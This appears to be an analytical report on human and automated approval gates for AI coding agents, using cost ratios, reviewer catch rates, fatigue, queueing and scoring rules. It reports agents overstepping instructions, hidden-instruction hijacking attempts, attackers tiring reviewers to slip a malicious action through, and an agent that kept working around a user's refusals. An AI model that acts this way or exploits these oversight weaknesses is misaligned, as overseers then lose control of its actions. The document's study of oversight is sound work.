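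Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an example based on use inside OpenAI:

| | Actions |
|---|---|
| Total | 10,000 |
| Stayed inside the sandbox | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewer agent | 720 |
| Approved | 713 |
| Denied | 7 |
| Stopped to ask the user | 3 |

After the other four denials, Codex found a safer way to continue. Under manual approval, all 720 requests would have gone to a person, a review rate of 7.2%. With Auto-review, the rate is 0.03%, or 240 times lower, with no change in the cost of harm or the risk of the actions. Trębacz and colleagues call the example illustrative and note that the proportions depend on the work and the sandbox setup.

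Whether the change saves money depends on the cost ratio. The reviewer agent denied 90.3% of artificial cases in which Codex overstepped its instructions, so it missed 9.7%. If five of the 720 requests were harmful and the same miss rate applied, a person who caught everything would prevent an average of about 0.5 more harmful actions than the agent, but would require 717 extra reviews. Manual approval would then be cheaper only if a harmful action cost more than about 1,500 times as much as a review. If only one request were harmful, the ratio would have to exceed about 7,400.

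The reviewer agent also approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved, which suggests a false-alarm rate of 0.9% if the users were right. That rate isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 0.4%, because it covers only requests to leave the sandbox. The miss rates aren't directly comparable either, because OpenAI used artificial cases and Anthropic used real ones.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products by trying to hijack the agents with instructions hidden in the content they read. All 720 attempts failed against each of three Claude models with auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of the difference seems to come from the models rather than the gates. Without a gate, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against the Claude models and 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

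Meta has applied risk scores to finished code changes rather than individual actions. According to *RADAR at Meta* (2026), its system reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000.

Claude Code users had lowered their own review rates before auto mode became the default. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.

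On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on several individual and team plans (Hall, *PSA*, 2026). On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most Claude apps would follow the next week. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. As with Codex, fewer decisions reach a person because the company changed the procedure, and neither company mentions a new estimate of the cost of harm in its account.

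### Approval rates and the base rate

The right setting depends heavily on the base rate, which can't be inferred from the published approval rates. Anthropic reported in August that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported in March, but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Users may reject a plan or a single command simply because they prefer another approach.

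Let a be the share of harmless prompts that users reject. If b is now the base rate among prompts and d is the users' catch rate, a rejection rate of 3% means that

bd + a(1 − b) = 0.03.

A 3% rejection rate doesn't determine the base rate of harmful actions, because the share of harmful actions users catch and the share of harmless actions they reject are also unknown. If users caught all harmful actions and never rejected a harmless one, the base rate would be 3%. If they caught 13.6% of harmful actions and rejected no harmless ones, it would be 22%. If they rejected 3% of both harmful and harmless actions, any base rate from 0 to 100% would fit.

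Anthropic graded coding sessions for harm only if its safety systems had flagged them. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the graded sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. These aren't base rates either, because they count sessions rather than actions and exclude unflagged sessions.

A classifier with a known miss rate can at least put a ceiling on the base rate. The harmful actions it flags can't outnumber all its flags, so

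b ≤ flagged share/(1 − m).

If the full pipeline flagged 0.4% of all the employees' tool calls and missed 17% of harmful ones, at most 0.5% of the calls were harmful. The switch to the first stage alone would then happen at a cost ratio of at least 160. With the stress test's miss rate of 70.3%, the maximum harmful share would be 1.3%. For Codex, seven denials in 10,000 actions and a miss rate of 9.7% imply that at most 0.08% of actions were harmful, not counting harm inside the sandbox.

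There is no corresponding lower bound, because every flag could be a false alarm. To establish a lower bound, a company would have to investigate the flagged actions and count those that would have done harm. In Anthropic's sample of 10,000 calls, that would mean checking about 40.

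## Reviewers who miss harm and queues that fill up

Because the threshold for review is 1/(dR), uncertainty about the catch rate d adds to the uncertainty about the cost ratio R. Two experiments described below put the catch rate at 5% and 76%. If the parties' cost ratios are 100 and 10,000, the effective ratio dR then lies between 5 and 7,600, which spans 3.2 orders of magnitude instead of 2. For the agent with log-uniform scores, the review rate would range from 12% to 65%, instead of 33% to 67%.

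Disagreements about harm and about how often reviewers catch it can also partly offset each other. If the party with the high estimate of harm thinks reviewers catch 5%, and the party with the low estimate thinks they catch 76%, their effective ratios are 500 and 76. Their thresholds would then differ by less than a factor of seven, even though their estimates of harm differ by a factor of 100.

### Anthropic's test of permission prompts

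In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of how well people review permission prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, but the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

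The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. A sample of this size puts the rate for similar testers between about 12% and 16%. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, however long the session.

At a cost ratio of 1,000, if reviewers catch only 13.6% of harmful actions, the effective ratio drops to 136 and the review threshold rises from 0.1% to 0.74%. The review rate then falls from 50% to about 36% for the log-uniform agent and from 16% to 3% for the lognormal agent, but stays at 1% for the two-cluster agent. As the catch rate falls from 17% to 5% during a session, the log-uniform agent's review rate should fall from 37% to 28%.

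Anthropic has an interest in the result, because it published the test in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The testers had nothing to lose, and a developer whose own database is at stake has more reason to read the prompt. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual. The fall during sessions is harder to interpret, because Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when the dangerous prompt appeared. The testers who had seen 50 prompts by then may have been the ones who click fastest.

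Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the classifier disagreed, which gives the full breakdown:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

If the classifier had sent the commands it flagged to these testers instead of blocking them, the gate would have stopped 137 commands, or 13%, instead of 89%. If the testers had checked the commands the classifier allowed, they would have caught 6 of 116, or 5%, raising the total from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers saw no warning, though, and might have paid more attention to a prompt that said "a classifier flagged this command".

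People caught much more in two other studies. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, participants who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the assigned task. The rate varied widely by action, with 79% blocking a public post that said the user was travelling but only 12% blocking a call to the airport to confirm a flight. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, volunteers with a conventional prompt rejected 45% of unsafe proposals.

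Bad actions were common in both studies, at 7 out of 18 in the first and half in the second. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous prompt per session, which is closer to real work, though probably more than most developers see. If people look less carefully for harm they rarely see, the catch rate in real use could be lower than in any of these studies.

### Better reviews or fewer

A reviewer's catch rate can depend on the information they are given, so a low rate doesn't always justify reviewing less, even though the rule taken literally would require it. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, notes that a reviewer can appear ineffective because the interface hid the evidence they needed. Zhong and colleagues count uninformative approval prompts as a factor in 31 of their 290 reports of file damage. One prompt asked for permission to run a setup script, which looks routine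 but could contain any code.

The study with volunteers tested four kinds of prompt, with 20 people for each. The most elaborate prompt restated the user's original instructions and summarised the combined effect of the proposed action and the steps that led to it.

| Prompt | Unsafe proposals caught | Harmless proposals rejected | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45% | 8% | 16.3 s |
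| With the exact details of the action | 57% | 10% | 23.4 s |
| With the user's instructions and a full log | 68% | 13% | 38.6 s |
| With a summary of the combined effect | 76% | 14% | 33.2 s |

The last two prompts contained the same facts. After statistical adjustment, unsafe approvals were 7.9 percentage points lower with the summary than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The researchers call the analysis exploratory and did not preregister it.

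This calculation measures harm in seconds of the reviewer's time and treats the median times as averages. The short prompt is better than no review when the expected harm, pH, is above 16.3/0.45, or 36 seconds. The summary takes 16.9 seconds longer and catches 31 percentage points more, so it is better than the short prompt when pH is above 16.9/0.31, or about 55 seconds. If the harm is four hours of lost work, the company should use no review below a risk of 0.25%, the short prompt from there to 0.38%, and the summary above that. Most actions worth reviewing should therefore get the summary. A different estimate of the disputed harm, H, would change both risk thresholds by the same factor.

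The potential gain from better review is also larger than the gain from moving the threshold. For the power-law agent at a cost ratio of 1,000, with reviewers who catch 13.6%, raising the threshold from 0.1% to 0.74% saves the equivalent of 0.006 reviews per action. The harm that reviewers see and approve at the new threshold is equivalent to 0.05 reviews per action, about eight times as much. Doubling the review time would be worthwhile if it raised the catch rate from 13.6% to 16%. For the log-uniform agent, which does far more harm, an increase of half a percentage point would be enough.

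The strongest objection is that careful reviewers also stop more harmless actions. People rejected 10 of 120 harmless proposals with the short prompt and 17 with the summary. If each mistaken rejection wastes ten minutes, the extra rejections add an average of 35 seconds per harmless review, twice as much as the extra reading. This estimate rests on a difference of only seven decisions, so the true figure could be much smaller or larger. But since nearly all live actions are harmless, a company should measure this lost time before it adopts a slower prompt.

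Sending fewer prompts did not make people more careful in the study of everyday actions. In one version, a language model approved 8 of the 18 actions and left 10 for the participants, including all 7 that went beyond the task. Participants blocked 53.9% of those 7, compared with 59.6% when participants reviewed all 18 actions. The difference could be due to chance. Eighteen prompts may also be too few to tire anyone, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit in longer sessions.

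Rejecting an action doesn't always prevent harm. A developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, but the agent carried on using another approach, and the developer couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit. The study suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone, which would help reviewers look harder at the irreversible ones.

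Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which is consistent with the rule even when reviewers are tired. With a catch rate of 5% and the ratio of 52,000 from the high estimate of harm, the effective ratio is 2,600 and the threshold is 0.04%.

### Reviewers who tire

If each review makes the next one less reliable, sending more actions to a person can let more harm through. Turan simulates this with a reviewer whose catch rate depends on ℓ, the number of reviews so far:

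r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

The reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first C reviews, where C is the reviewer's capacity. The catch rate then falls by 2 percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20%, where it stays. Turan tested this reviewer on the 125 labelled actions from the coding-agent test at different thresholds. A dangerous action gets through if the guard doesn't escalate it or if the reviewer misses it.

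| Capacity | Share escalated at the best threshold | Harm let through at the best threshold | Harm let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Reviews cost nothing in this simulation, so the cost ratio doesn't affect the result. Even a party that considered harm infinitely expensive would stop at a review rate of 64% or 72%. This kind of fatigue therefore caps the review rate, and two parties whose ratios are both high enough to reach the cap will choose the same rate even if they disagree about harm.

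Turan states that the result's shape follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about real people. The shape also depends on the order of the reviews. Escalating a harmless action does damage only if the reviewer sees it before a dangerous one. If the reviewer saw actions in order from the highest score to the lowest, extra actions would go to the end of the queue and could not affect earlier reviews. Escalating everything would then let the least harm through. A company can't sort a whole day's actions in advance, because the agent is waiting for answers, but it can have the reviewer see the riskiest waiting action first.

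Turan credits the idea of a tiring reviewer to *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026), which assumes a different curve. Its simulated expert improves at first and declines later. In one example, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and falls towards 70%. On that curve, someone who reviews very little never reaches peak accuracy, so too few reviews can also lower the catch rate.

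Anthropic's figures match neither curve, because its testers caught less at the start than Turan's exhausted reviewer does. Suppose a reviewer catches 17% of dangerous actions in the first 50 reviews and 5% after that. If the company escalates all 125 actions and the 83 dangerous ones are evenly spread, the reviewer catches about 8 of them. If a perfect guard escalates only the 83 dangerous actions, the reviewer catches about 10, so reducing fatigue helps little when the starting rate is this low.

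An attacker can also tire a reviewer on purpose. In another of Turan's simulations, with a capacity of 25, the attacker hides one malicious action behind a series of routine ones. If the guard escalates 88% of the routine actions, the attack succeeds 40% of the time after 50 routine actions. If the guard escalates 26%, the attack doesn't succeed until after about 100. A party that sets a very low threshold because it fears attacks could therefore make this kind of attack easier.

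Some people stop reviewing altogether. In 80 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the user had allowed all actions without a prompt, which reduces the catch rate to zero. The researchers explain that the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts per session. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that even people who keep approving actions may do so out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, not because they trust the agent more.

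### Queues that raise the price of a review

The review cost also depends on how busy the reviewers are. When people are waiting on other actions in the queue, a two-minute review delays them all. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models this effect for a team that checks AI-written drafts. In the model, drafts arrive at random, and errors the team misses can return later as extra work.

If the team is busy for a share ρ of its time, the average wait is proportional to ρ/(1 − ρ), other things being equal. This factor is 1 when the team is busy half the time and 9 when it is busy 90% of the time. An extra hour of checking delays everyone else, and θ is the loss from that delay, so θ rises steeply as the team approaches full capacity.

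For a draft with error probability π, the reviewer chooses the checking time t that minimises

θt + πKe^(−κt),

where K is the loss from an escaped error and κ measures how quickly checking finds errors. The first moment of checking reduces the expected loss at a rate of κπK and costs θ, so checking is worthwhile only if

π > θ/(κK).

This has the same form as c/(dH), with the price of the reviewer's time in place of a fixed review cost. Above the threshold, the best checking time grows with the logarithm of the risk. If some errors can't be found however long the reviewer checks, their share reduces K in the formula, just as a low catch rate reduces H.

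The price θ affects how much people check, and how much they check affects θ. Bartolucci and Vivo therefore look for a fixed point, a value of θ that leads to the amount of checking that produces it. In their worked example, risky drafts become more common while the loss and the reviewers' skill stay the same. θ rises from 0.43 to 1.32, and the threshold rises from 10.6% to 32.9%. The team becomes more selective as more drafts contain errors, even without fatigue or carelessness. The example uses chosen values, not data from a real team. The fixed-point equation can also have several solutions, and they report the least congested one.

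A simplified version shows what congestion does to the dispute over the cost ratio. Suppose the reviewers could handle at most 60% of the agent's actions, and the price of a review is its normal cost multiplied by

1/(1 − v/0.6),

where v is the review rate. The effective ratio is then R(1 − v/0.6). For the log-uniform agent, the review rate is a sixth of the base-10 logarithm of the effective ratio, so the fixed point solves

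v = [log10 R + log10(1 − v/0.6)]/6.

At a ratio of 100, start from the uncongested rate of 33%. The right-hand side gives 27%. Putting 27% back in gives 29%, and further steps settle at 28.6%. The same method gives the other ratios:

| Cost ratio | Rate without congestion | Rate with congestion | Price of a $2 review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 29% | $3.83 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 41% | $6.48 |
| 10,000 | 67% | 52% | $15.08 |

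The review rate now differs by 23 percentage points across the disputed range, instead of 33. The party with the higher ratio wants more reviews, but adding reviews raises the cost of each one. Also lowering the catch rate to 13.6% gives review rates of 17% and 43% at the two ends of the range.

The general formula for the slope follows from differentiating the equation. If g is the density of log scores at the threshold and k is the maximum share the reviewers can handle,

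dv / d(log10 R) = g / [1 + g/(2.3(k − v))].

Without congestion the slope is g, as before, but with congestion it approaches zero as v approaches k. Congestion therefore has little effect on an agent that sends few actions to review relative to capacity. With the same capacity of 60% and a cost ratio of 10,000, congestion lowers the power-law agent's review rate only from 10% to 8.6%. With a capacity of 5%, the rate would fall to 3.3%.

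### A fixed review budget

A company can avoid the feedback by deciding in advance how many actions people will review. If it always reviews the 20% of actions with the highest scores, that rate stays fixed whatever anyone believes about harm, and the dispute is only about how much harm the unreviewed actions cause. The table compares the two approaches for the log-uniform agent, with 10,000 actions a day, a constant review cost of $2 and a perfect reviewer.

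| | Reviews per day | Cost of reviews | Cost of unreviewed harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review rule, ratio of 100 | 3,300 | $6,700 | $1,400 |
| Review rule, ratio of 10,000 | 6,700 | $13,300 | $1,400 |
| 20% budget, ratio of 100 | 2,000 | $4,000 | $9,100 |
| 20% budget, ratio of 10,000 | 2,000 | $4,000 | $913,000 |

Under the review rule, the parties want to spend different amounts on reviews, but each expects about the same cost from the harm that remains. Under the budget, they spend the same amount on reviews, but their estimates of what the remaining harm costs differ by a factor of 100.

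A review budget also implies a cost ratio. Reviewing the top 20% of these scores sets the threshold at 6.3%, which is the best choice only if the ratio is 16. Both parties should want a larger budget, because the last review in this one prevents harm worth 6.3 reviews by the low estimate and 631 by the high one. At a budget of 50%, they would disagree about whether to raise or lower it, because the last review would prevent harm worth a tenth of a review by the low estimate and ten reviews by the high one.

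The implied cost ratio changes with the agent's workload if the company budgets for a fixed number of reviewers instead of a share of actions. If the agent doubles its output to 20,000 actions a day and the team still reviews 2,000, the review rate falls to 10% and the threshold rises to 25%. The company then acts as if the cost ratio were 4, even though its view of how bad the harm is hasn't changed.

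Slowing the agent avoids this. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, risk level and period. When the load exceeds that limit, it recommends that the company delay the agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. The excess actions then wait instead of running unreviewed, but the company loses some of the agents' output.

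Reid and colleagues also recommend putting known errors into the approval queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. This can reduce uncertainty about the catch rate much faster than incident records can reduce uncertainty about harm. If reviewers catch 14 of 100 planted errors, the 95% interval for the catch rate is about 8% to 22%. Across that interval, the log-uniform agent's review rate changes by about 7 percentage points. The planted errors have to be rare and the workload normal, or the test will measure reviewers who are more alert than usual.

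A company can set a reliability target instead of a fixed number of reviews, and review as much work as the target requires. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. Since their accuracy was almost equal, the gap probably reflects how well each system identifies its own likely errors. Under a reliability target, the review rate depends on that ability, and the parties have to agree on the target instead of the cost ratio.

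## Averaging over the plausible ratios

People who can't agree on a cost ratio may still be able to say how likely each ratio is. They can then take the Bayesian approach, which expresses uncertainty as probabilities, and pick the threshold with the lowest expected cost. That threshold depends on whether the harm cost or the review cost is uncertain, and a range of ratios doesn't show which one is.

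### The mean harm sets the threshold

Suppose a review costs $2 and the parties are unsure only about the harm cost. The mean harm cost then replaces H in the rule, just as it does when losses vary between incidents, and review pays when

p > c/(mean H) = 1/(mean R).

Nothing else about the belief affects the threshold. For a log-uniform belief between R1 and R2, the mean ratio is

(R2 − R1)/ln(R2/R1).

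For ratios between 100 and 10,000, the mean is 9,900/4.605, or about 2,150, and the median is 1,000. Using the mean instead of the median lowers the review threshold from 0.1% to 0.047%. The review rate rises from 50% to 56% for the log-uniform agent, from 16% to 25% for the lognormal agent and from 1% to 2.1% for the power-law agent.

The middle ratio of 1,000 is too low to use, as an action scored 0.07% shows. At that ratio, the action's expected harm is worth 0.7 reviews, so the company would let it run. But the harm would be worth 7 reviews at the highest plausible ratio, 10,000, and 0.07 reviews at the lowest, 100. Averaged over all the plausible ratios, weighted by how likely each one is, the expected harm is worth 1.5 reviews, which is enough to justify reviewing the action.

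The mean therefore depends mostly on the top of the range. If the parties raise the top by a factor of ten, to 100,000, the mean ratio rises to about 14,500. If they instead lower the bottom by a factor of ten, to 10, the mean falls only to about 1,450.

The same effect appears with the ratios based on wages and outages (140, 1,100 and 52,000). If all three are equally likely, the mean ratio is about 17,800. If the highest has a 10% probability and the other two have 45% each, the mean is still about 5,800, and nine-tenths of it comes from the highest ratio.

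### Why one range gives two answers

Suppose the parties agree on the harm cost but not on the review cost, perhaps because nobody knows how long a proper review takes. Review is worthwhile when p × H is above the mean review cost, so the threshold for p is the mean of 1/R. For the same log-uniform belief, the threshold is 0.215%, equivalent to a ratio of about 465.

For example, the cost ratio could be either 100 or 10,000, with equal probability, and an action could score 0.1%.

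| | Harm cost | Review cost | Ratio implied by the means | Expected harm | Expected review cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm uncertain | $200 or $20,000 | $2 | 5,050 | $10.10 | $2 | Review |
| Review cost uncertain | $20,000 | $2 or $200 | 198 | $20 | $101 | Let it run |

Both rows use the same ratios and probabilities, but the amounts of money differ. When the harm is uncertain, the high ratio dominates the average because the most money is at stake there. When the review cost is uncertain, the low ratio dominates for the same reason.

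If both costs are uncertain, the threshold is the mean review cost divided by the mean harm cost. The parties should therefore state their beliefs about each cost in dollars and divide only after averaging. In the coding-agent dispute, most of the disagreement is about harm, so 2,150 is the more suitable answer. If the catch rate d is also uncertain, the mean of dH replaces the mean of H.

### What settling the dispute is worth

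The threshold with the lowest average cost across the plausible ratios is usually not the best one for the true ratio. The average extra cost, or regret, is what the company would expect to save by knowing the ratio, so it is the most the company should pay to find out.

For log-uniform scores, the regret formula is (x − 1 − ln x)/13.8, where x is the true ratio divided by the one in use. If the company uses the mean ratio, x averages 1, and the first two terms cancel. That leaves

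average regret = [ln(mean R) − mean of ln R]/13.8 = ln(2,150/1,000)/13.8 ≈ 0.055.

This is 0.055 reviews per action, or some 550 reviews a day for an agent that takes 10,000 actions. At $2 each, settling the ratio would save about $1,100 a day, roughly a tenth of the total cost of reviews and unreviewed harm. The same belief gives these averages for other choices:

| Ratio in use | Average regret, in reviews a day |
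|---|---|
| 100 | 13,200 |
| 1,000 | 830 |
| 2,150 | 550 |
| 10,000 | 1,100 |

Always using the highest ratio costs twice as much as using the mean, and always using the lowest costs 24 times as much.

A rough estimate of the ratio provides most of the benefit of an exact one. If an investigation shows only whether the ratio is above or below 1,000, the company can use the mean of the remaining tenfold range, and its average regret falls from 550 reviews a day to about 150.

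The saving is about 125 reviews a day for the power-law agent and nothing for the two-cluster agent. A company can calculate its own saving from its score log before spending anything on settling the argument.

### Scores that average over ratios

A company may have to choose between several scorers before anyone agrees on the ratio, but common measures of accuracy already contain an assumption about it. Flores and colleagues show this with a cost model in which acting on a flag costs C, whether or not the flag is right, and missing a case costs L. They define the relative cost as C/L. In review, C is the review cost and L is the harm cost, so the relative cost, k, is 1/R.

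A perfect scorer would flag every harmful action and nothing else. Measured in units of the harm cost, an imperfect scorer adds k for each harmless action it flags and 1 − k for each harmful action it misses, because the perfect scorer would have spent k on reviewing that action. With base rate b, false-alarm rate f and miss rate m, the extra cost per action is

E(k) = k(1 − b)f + (1 − k)bm.

Flores and colleagues call this quantity regret. It differs from the regret in the previous calculation, which compares two thresholds for the same scorer. Both f and m depend on k, because the scorer flags actions that score above k.

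The *Brier score* is the average of (y − p)², where y is 1 for a harmful action and 0 for a harmless one. A harmless action with score p triggers a false alarm at every k below p, and the integral of k from 0 to p is p²/2. A harmful action goes unflagged at every k above p, and the integral of 1 − k from p to 1 is (1 − p)²/2. The Brier score is therefore twice the average of E(k) when k is uniform between 0 and 1.

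That weighting is a poor match for an approval gate because it puts half of the weight on ratios between 1 and 2 and only 1% on ratios between 100 and 10,000.

*Log loss* is the average of −ln p for harmful actions and −ln(1 − p) for harmless ones. It adds up E(k) uniformly over the log-odds, ln[k/(1 − k)]. At high ratios, this gives almost equal weight to every tenfold range of R, including those far outside the disputed range.

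Both are *proper scoring rules*, which means a scorer does best on average by reporting the true probability. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, credit Schervish with the general result that every strictly proper rule is a mixture of cost-weighted errors. Choosing such a rule therefore means choosing how much weight to give each cost ratio, even if unintentionally.

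Other popular measures are less suitable. Accuracy corresponds to a single ratio, 2 (k = 1/2). The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures how well a scorer ranks cases. If the scores are calibrated, AUC weights the ratios by the scorer's own distribution of scores, so two scorers can be judged on different mixtures of ratios. Flores and colleagues had a language model classify the measures used in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At two of them, more than half of the papers used accuracy, while fewer than 15% used proper scoring rules.

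### Limiting the average to the disputed range

Flores and colleagues solve the problem of irrelevant ratios by averaging only over values of k between two limits, k1 and k2. For ratios from 100 to 10,000, k1 is 0.0001 and k2 is 0.01. Let q be the score after *clipping*, which raises any score below k1 to k1 and lowers any score above k2 to k2. Let z be k2 for harmful actions and k1 for harmless ones, which is what a perfect scorer's output becomes after clipping. The average for k uniform over the range is

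[mean of (y − q)² − mean of (y − z)²] / [2(k2 − k1)],

and for uniform log-odds it is

[mean of ln(1 − |y − z|) − mean of ln(1 − |y − q|)] / [ln(k2/(1 − k2)) − ln(k1/(1 − k1))].

The paper's theorems omit the 2 from the Brier version and reverse the sign of the log-loss version. Omitting the 2 doesn't change how the Brier version ranks scorers, but the reversed sign makes the printed log-loss formula give negative costs.

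Limiting the range of thresholds can reverse a ranking. Flores and colleagues repeated a simulation by critics of the Brier score in which 20% of patients have a disease. A highly sensitive test had a Brier score of 0.41, worse than the 0.20 for assuming that nobody is ill (lower is better). Over thresholds from 5% to 20%, the test did better, scoring 0.12 against 0.35.

The two limited averages also weight the range differently. For example, a harmful action scored 0.5% goes unreviewed at ratios from 100 to 200. Those ratios cover half of the range of k, but only 0.3 decades out of two on a log scale, so the Brier version counts 50% of the harm cost for this action and the log-loss version counts 15%.

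Neither version suits the dispute in the running example, because both hold the harm cost fixed and let the review cost vary. Flores and colleagues note that their averages are meaningful only if the cost of a missed case stays the same across scenarios. If the review cost is known and the harm cost is uncertain, the average has to be in units of the review cost. For a log-uniform belief, the same kind of integration gives

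- ln(q/k1)/ln(k2/k1) for a harmless action
- [1/q − 1/k2 − ln(k2/q)]/ln(k2/k1) for a harmful action

This is a proper scoring rule within the range. The penalty for a harmful action is equivalent to about 22 reviews if the action was scored 0.5% and about 2,150 if it was scored 0.01%.

The choice of average can decide which setting a company uses. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the first stage of Claude Code's auto mode alone has a lower cost than the full pipeline at ratios above 780. With fixed error rates, E(k) is linear in k, so averaging it over k gives the same result as evaluating it at the mean k. Over the disputed range, the Brier weights are equivalent to a single ratio of 198 and the log-loss weights to one of 464, so both favour the full pipeline. If the harm is uncertain and the review cost is known, the average is equivalent to a ratio of 2,150, which favours the first stage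 alone.

### Decision curves

Medical researchers often plot a model's benefit at each threshold instead of averaging. This method, called decision curve analysis, dates from 2006. According to *Decision curve analysis*, its key idea is the threshold probability, the lowest predicted risk at which a doctor or patient would choose treatment. The threshold determines who gets treatment and how heavily each unnecessary treatment counts.

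The quantity on the vertical axis is *net benefit*. In the vocabulary of review, it is

(1 − m)b − f(1 − b) × k/(1 − k),

or the share of actions that are harmful and flagged, minus a penalty for false alarms. Since k/(1 − k) equals 1/(R − 1), 99 false alarms cancel one catch at a ratio of 100. The table applies this to auto mode's two settings, assuming perfect reviewers and 10 harmful actions in 10,000.

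| Net benefit per 10,000 actions | Ratio 100 | Ratio 1,000 | Ratio 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full pipeline | 7.9 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| First stage alone | 0.8 | 8.5 | 9.3 |
| Review everything | −90.9 | 0.0 | 9.0 |

The plot shows that the first stage alone is a bad choice if the ratio might be 100. But the curves cross, so no option is best at every ratio.

Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, prove that net benefit equals b − E(k)/(1 − k). At any one threshold, net benefit and the Brier curve (a plot of 2E(k) against k) therefore favour the same model. Their averages across thresholds can favour different models, because net benefit keeps the cost of a missed case fixed, while the Brier curve keeps the sum of the two error costs fixed.

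This disagreement makes little difference for approval gates. Between ratios of 100 and 10,000, 1 − k stays between 0.99 and 0.9999, so both conventions hold the harm cost almost constant. The disagreement matters more in medicine, where thresholds of 10% or 20% are common and both costs may change together. In prostate screening, for example, Millard and colleagues explain that as patients age, a missed cancer takes away fewer years of life and biopsy complications become more likely. They recommend deriving the weights from the situation instead of accepting either default.

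They also suggest adding a curve that shows the highest net benefit a scorer could reach at each ratio with the best threshold. The gap between the two curves is the net benefit that recalibration could add.

### The convex hull method

A company can discard some scorers without assigning any weights. Provost and Fawcett's *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* plots each scorer as a point, with its false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the share of harmful actions it flags on the vertical axis. It adds points for reviewing nothing and reviewing everything, then draws the *convex hull*, the outline an elastic band would form around all the points. A scorer that isn't on the hull's upper-left edge can't be the cheapest at any ratio.

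Here are four invented scorers with fixed thresholds:

| Scorer | False-alarm rate | Harmful actions flagged | Ratios at which it is cheapest (base rate 1 in 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 60% | 18–301 |
| B | 5% | 70% | none |
| C | 10% | 90% | 301–8,992 |
| D | 20% | 88% | none |

D raises more false alarms than C and misses more harmful actions. B raises fewer false alarms than C and misses fewer harmful actions than A, but at every ratio at least one of A and C has a lower cost than B. B's cost is lower than A's only at ratios above 401, and lower than C's only below 251.

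To find these limits, compare the slopes between neighbouring points. Two scorers cost the same when the slope of the line between them equals

(1 − b)/[b(R − 1)].

From A to C, the share flagged rises by 30 percentage points and the false-alarm rate by 9, so the slope is 3.33. With b = 0.001, R − 1 is 999/3.33, or 300, so the switch comes at a ratio of 301. A lower base rate would raise the limits but leave the same scorers on the hull.

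Provost and Fawcett also prove that random mixing can reach any point on the edge. If the company sends four-ninths of its actions, chosen at random, to C and the rest to A, the mixture has the same 5% false-alarm rate as B but flags 73% of harmful actions instead of B's 70%.

The method shows whether a dispute over the cost ratio affects which scorer is best. In one example, a false alarm costs $10 to $20, a miss costs $200 to $250, and harmless cases are five times as common as harmful ones. The same classifier is best throughout that range. With a wider range of costs, three classifiers are each best in part of the range. The best classifier usually seems to depend on the ratio, since a single classifier was best at every ratio on only one of the ten public datasets tested.

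Keeping A and C lets the company "defer" the choice of ratio until the system runs, as Provost and Fawcett put it, but someone still has to choose before the first action arrives. If costs remain unknown, Provost and Fawcett propose adjusting the system by feedback, making it less sensitive when it raises too many false alarms and more sensitive when it finds too few cases. This works less well for an approval gate, because reviewers see false alarms every day but a serious miss may take months to appear. A company that adjusts in response to complaints will therefore probably review too little.

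### When the disagreement is about values

Probabilities suit disputes about facts, but part of the dispute over harm is about whose losses should count. *Decision curve analysis revisited* says that the ratio of loss to profit behind a medical threshold is typically subjective and varies between clinicians and between patients. A patient's dislike of a treatment's side effects is a preference, not a mistake that better data would correct.

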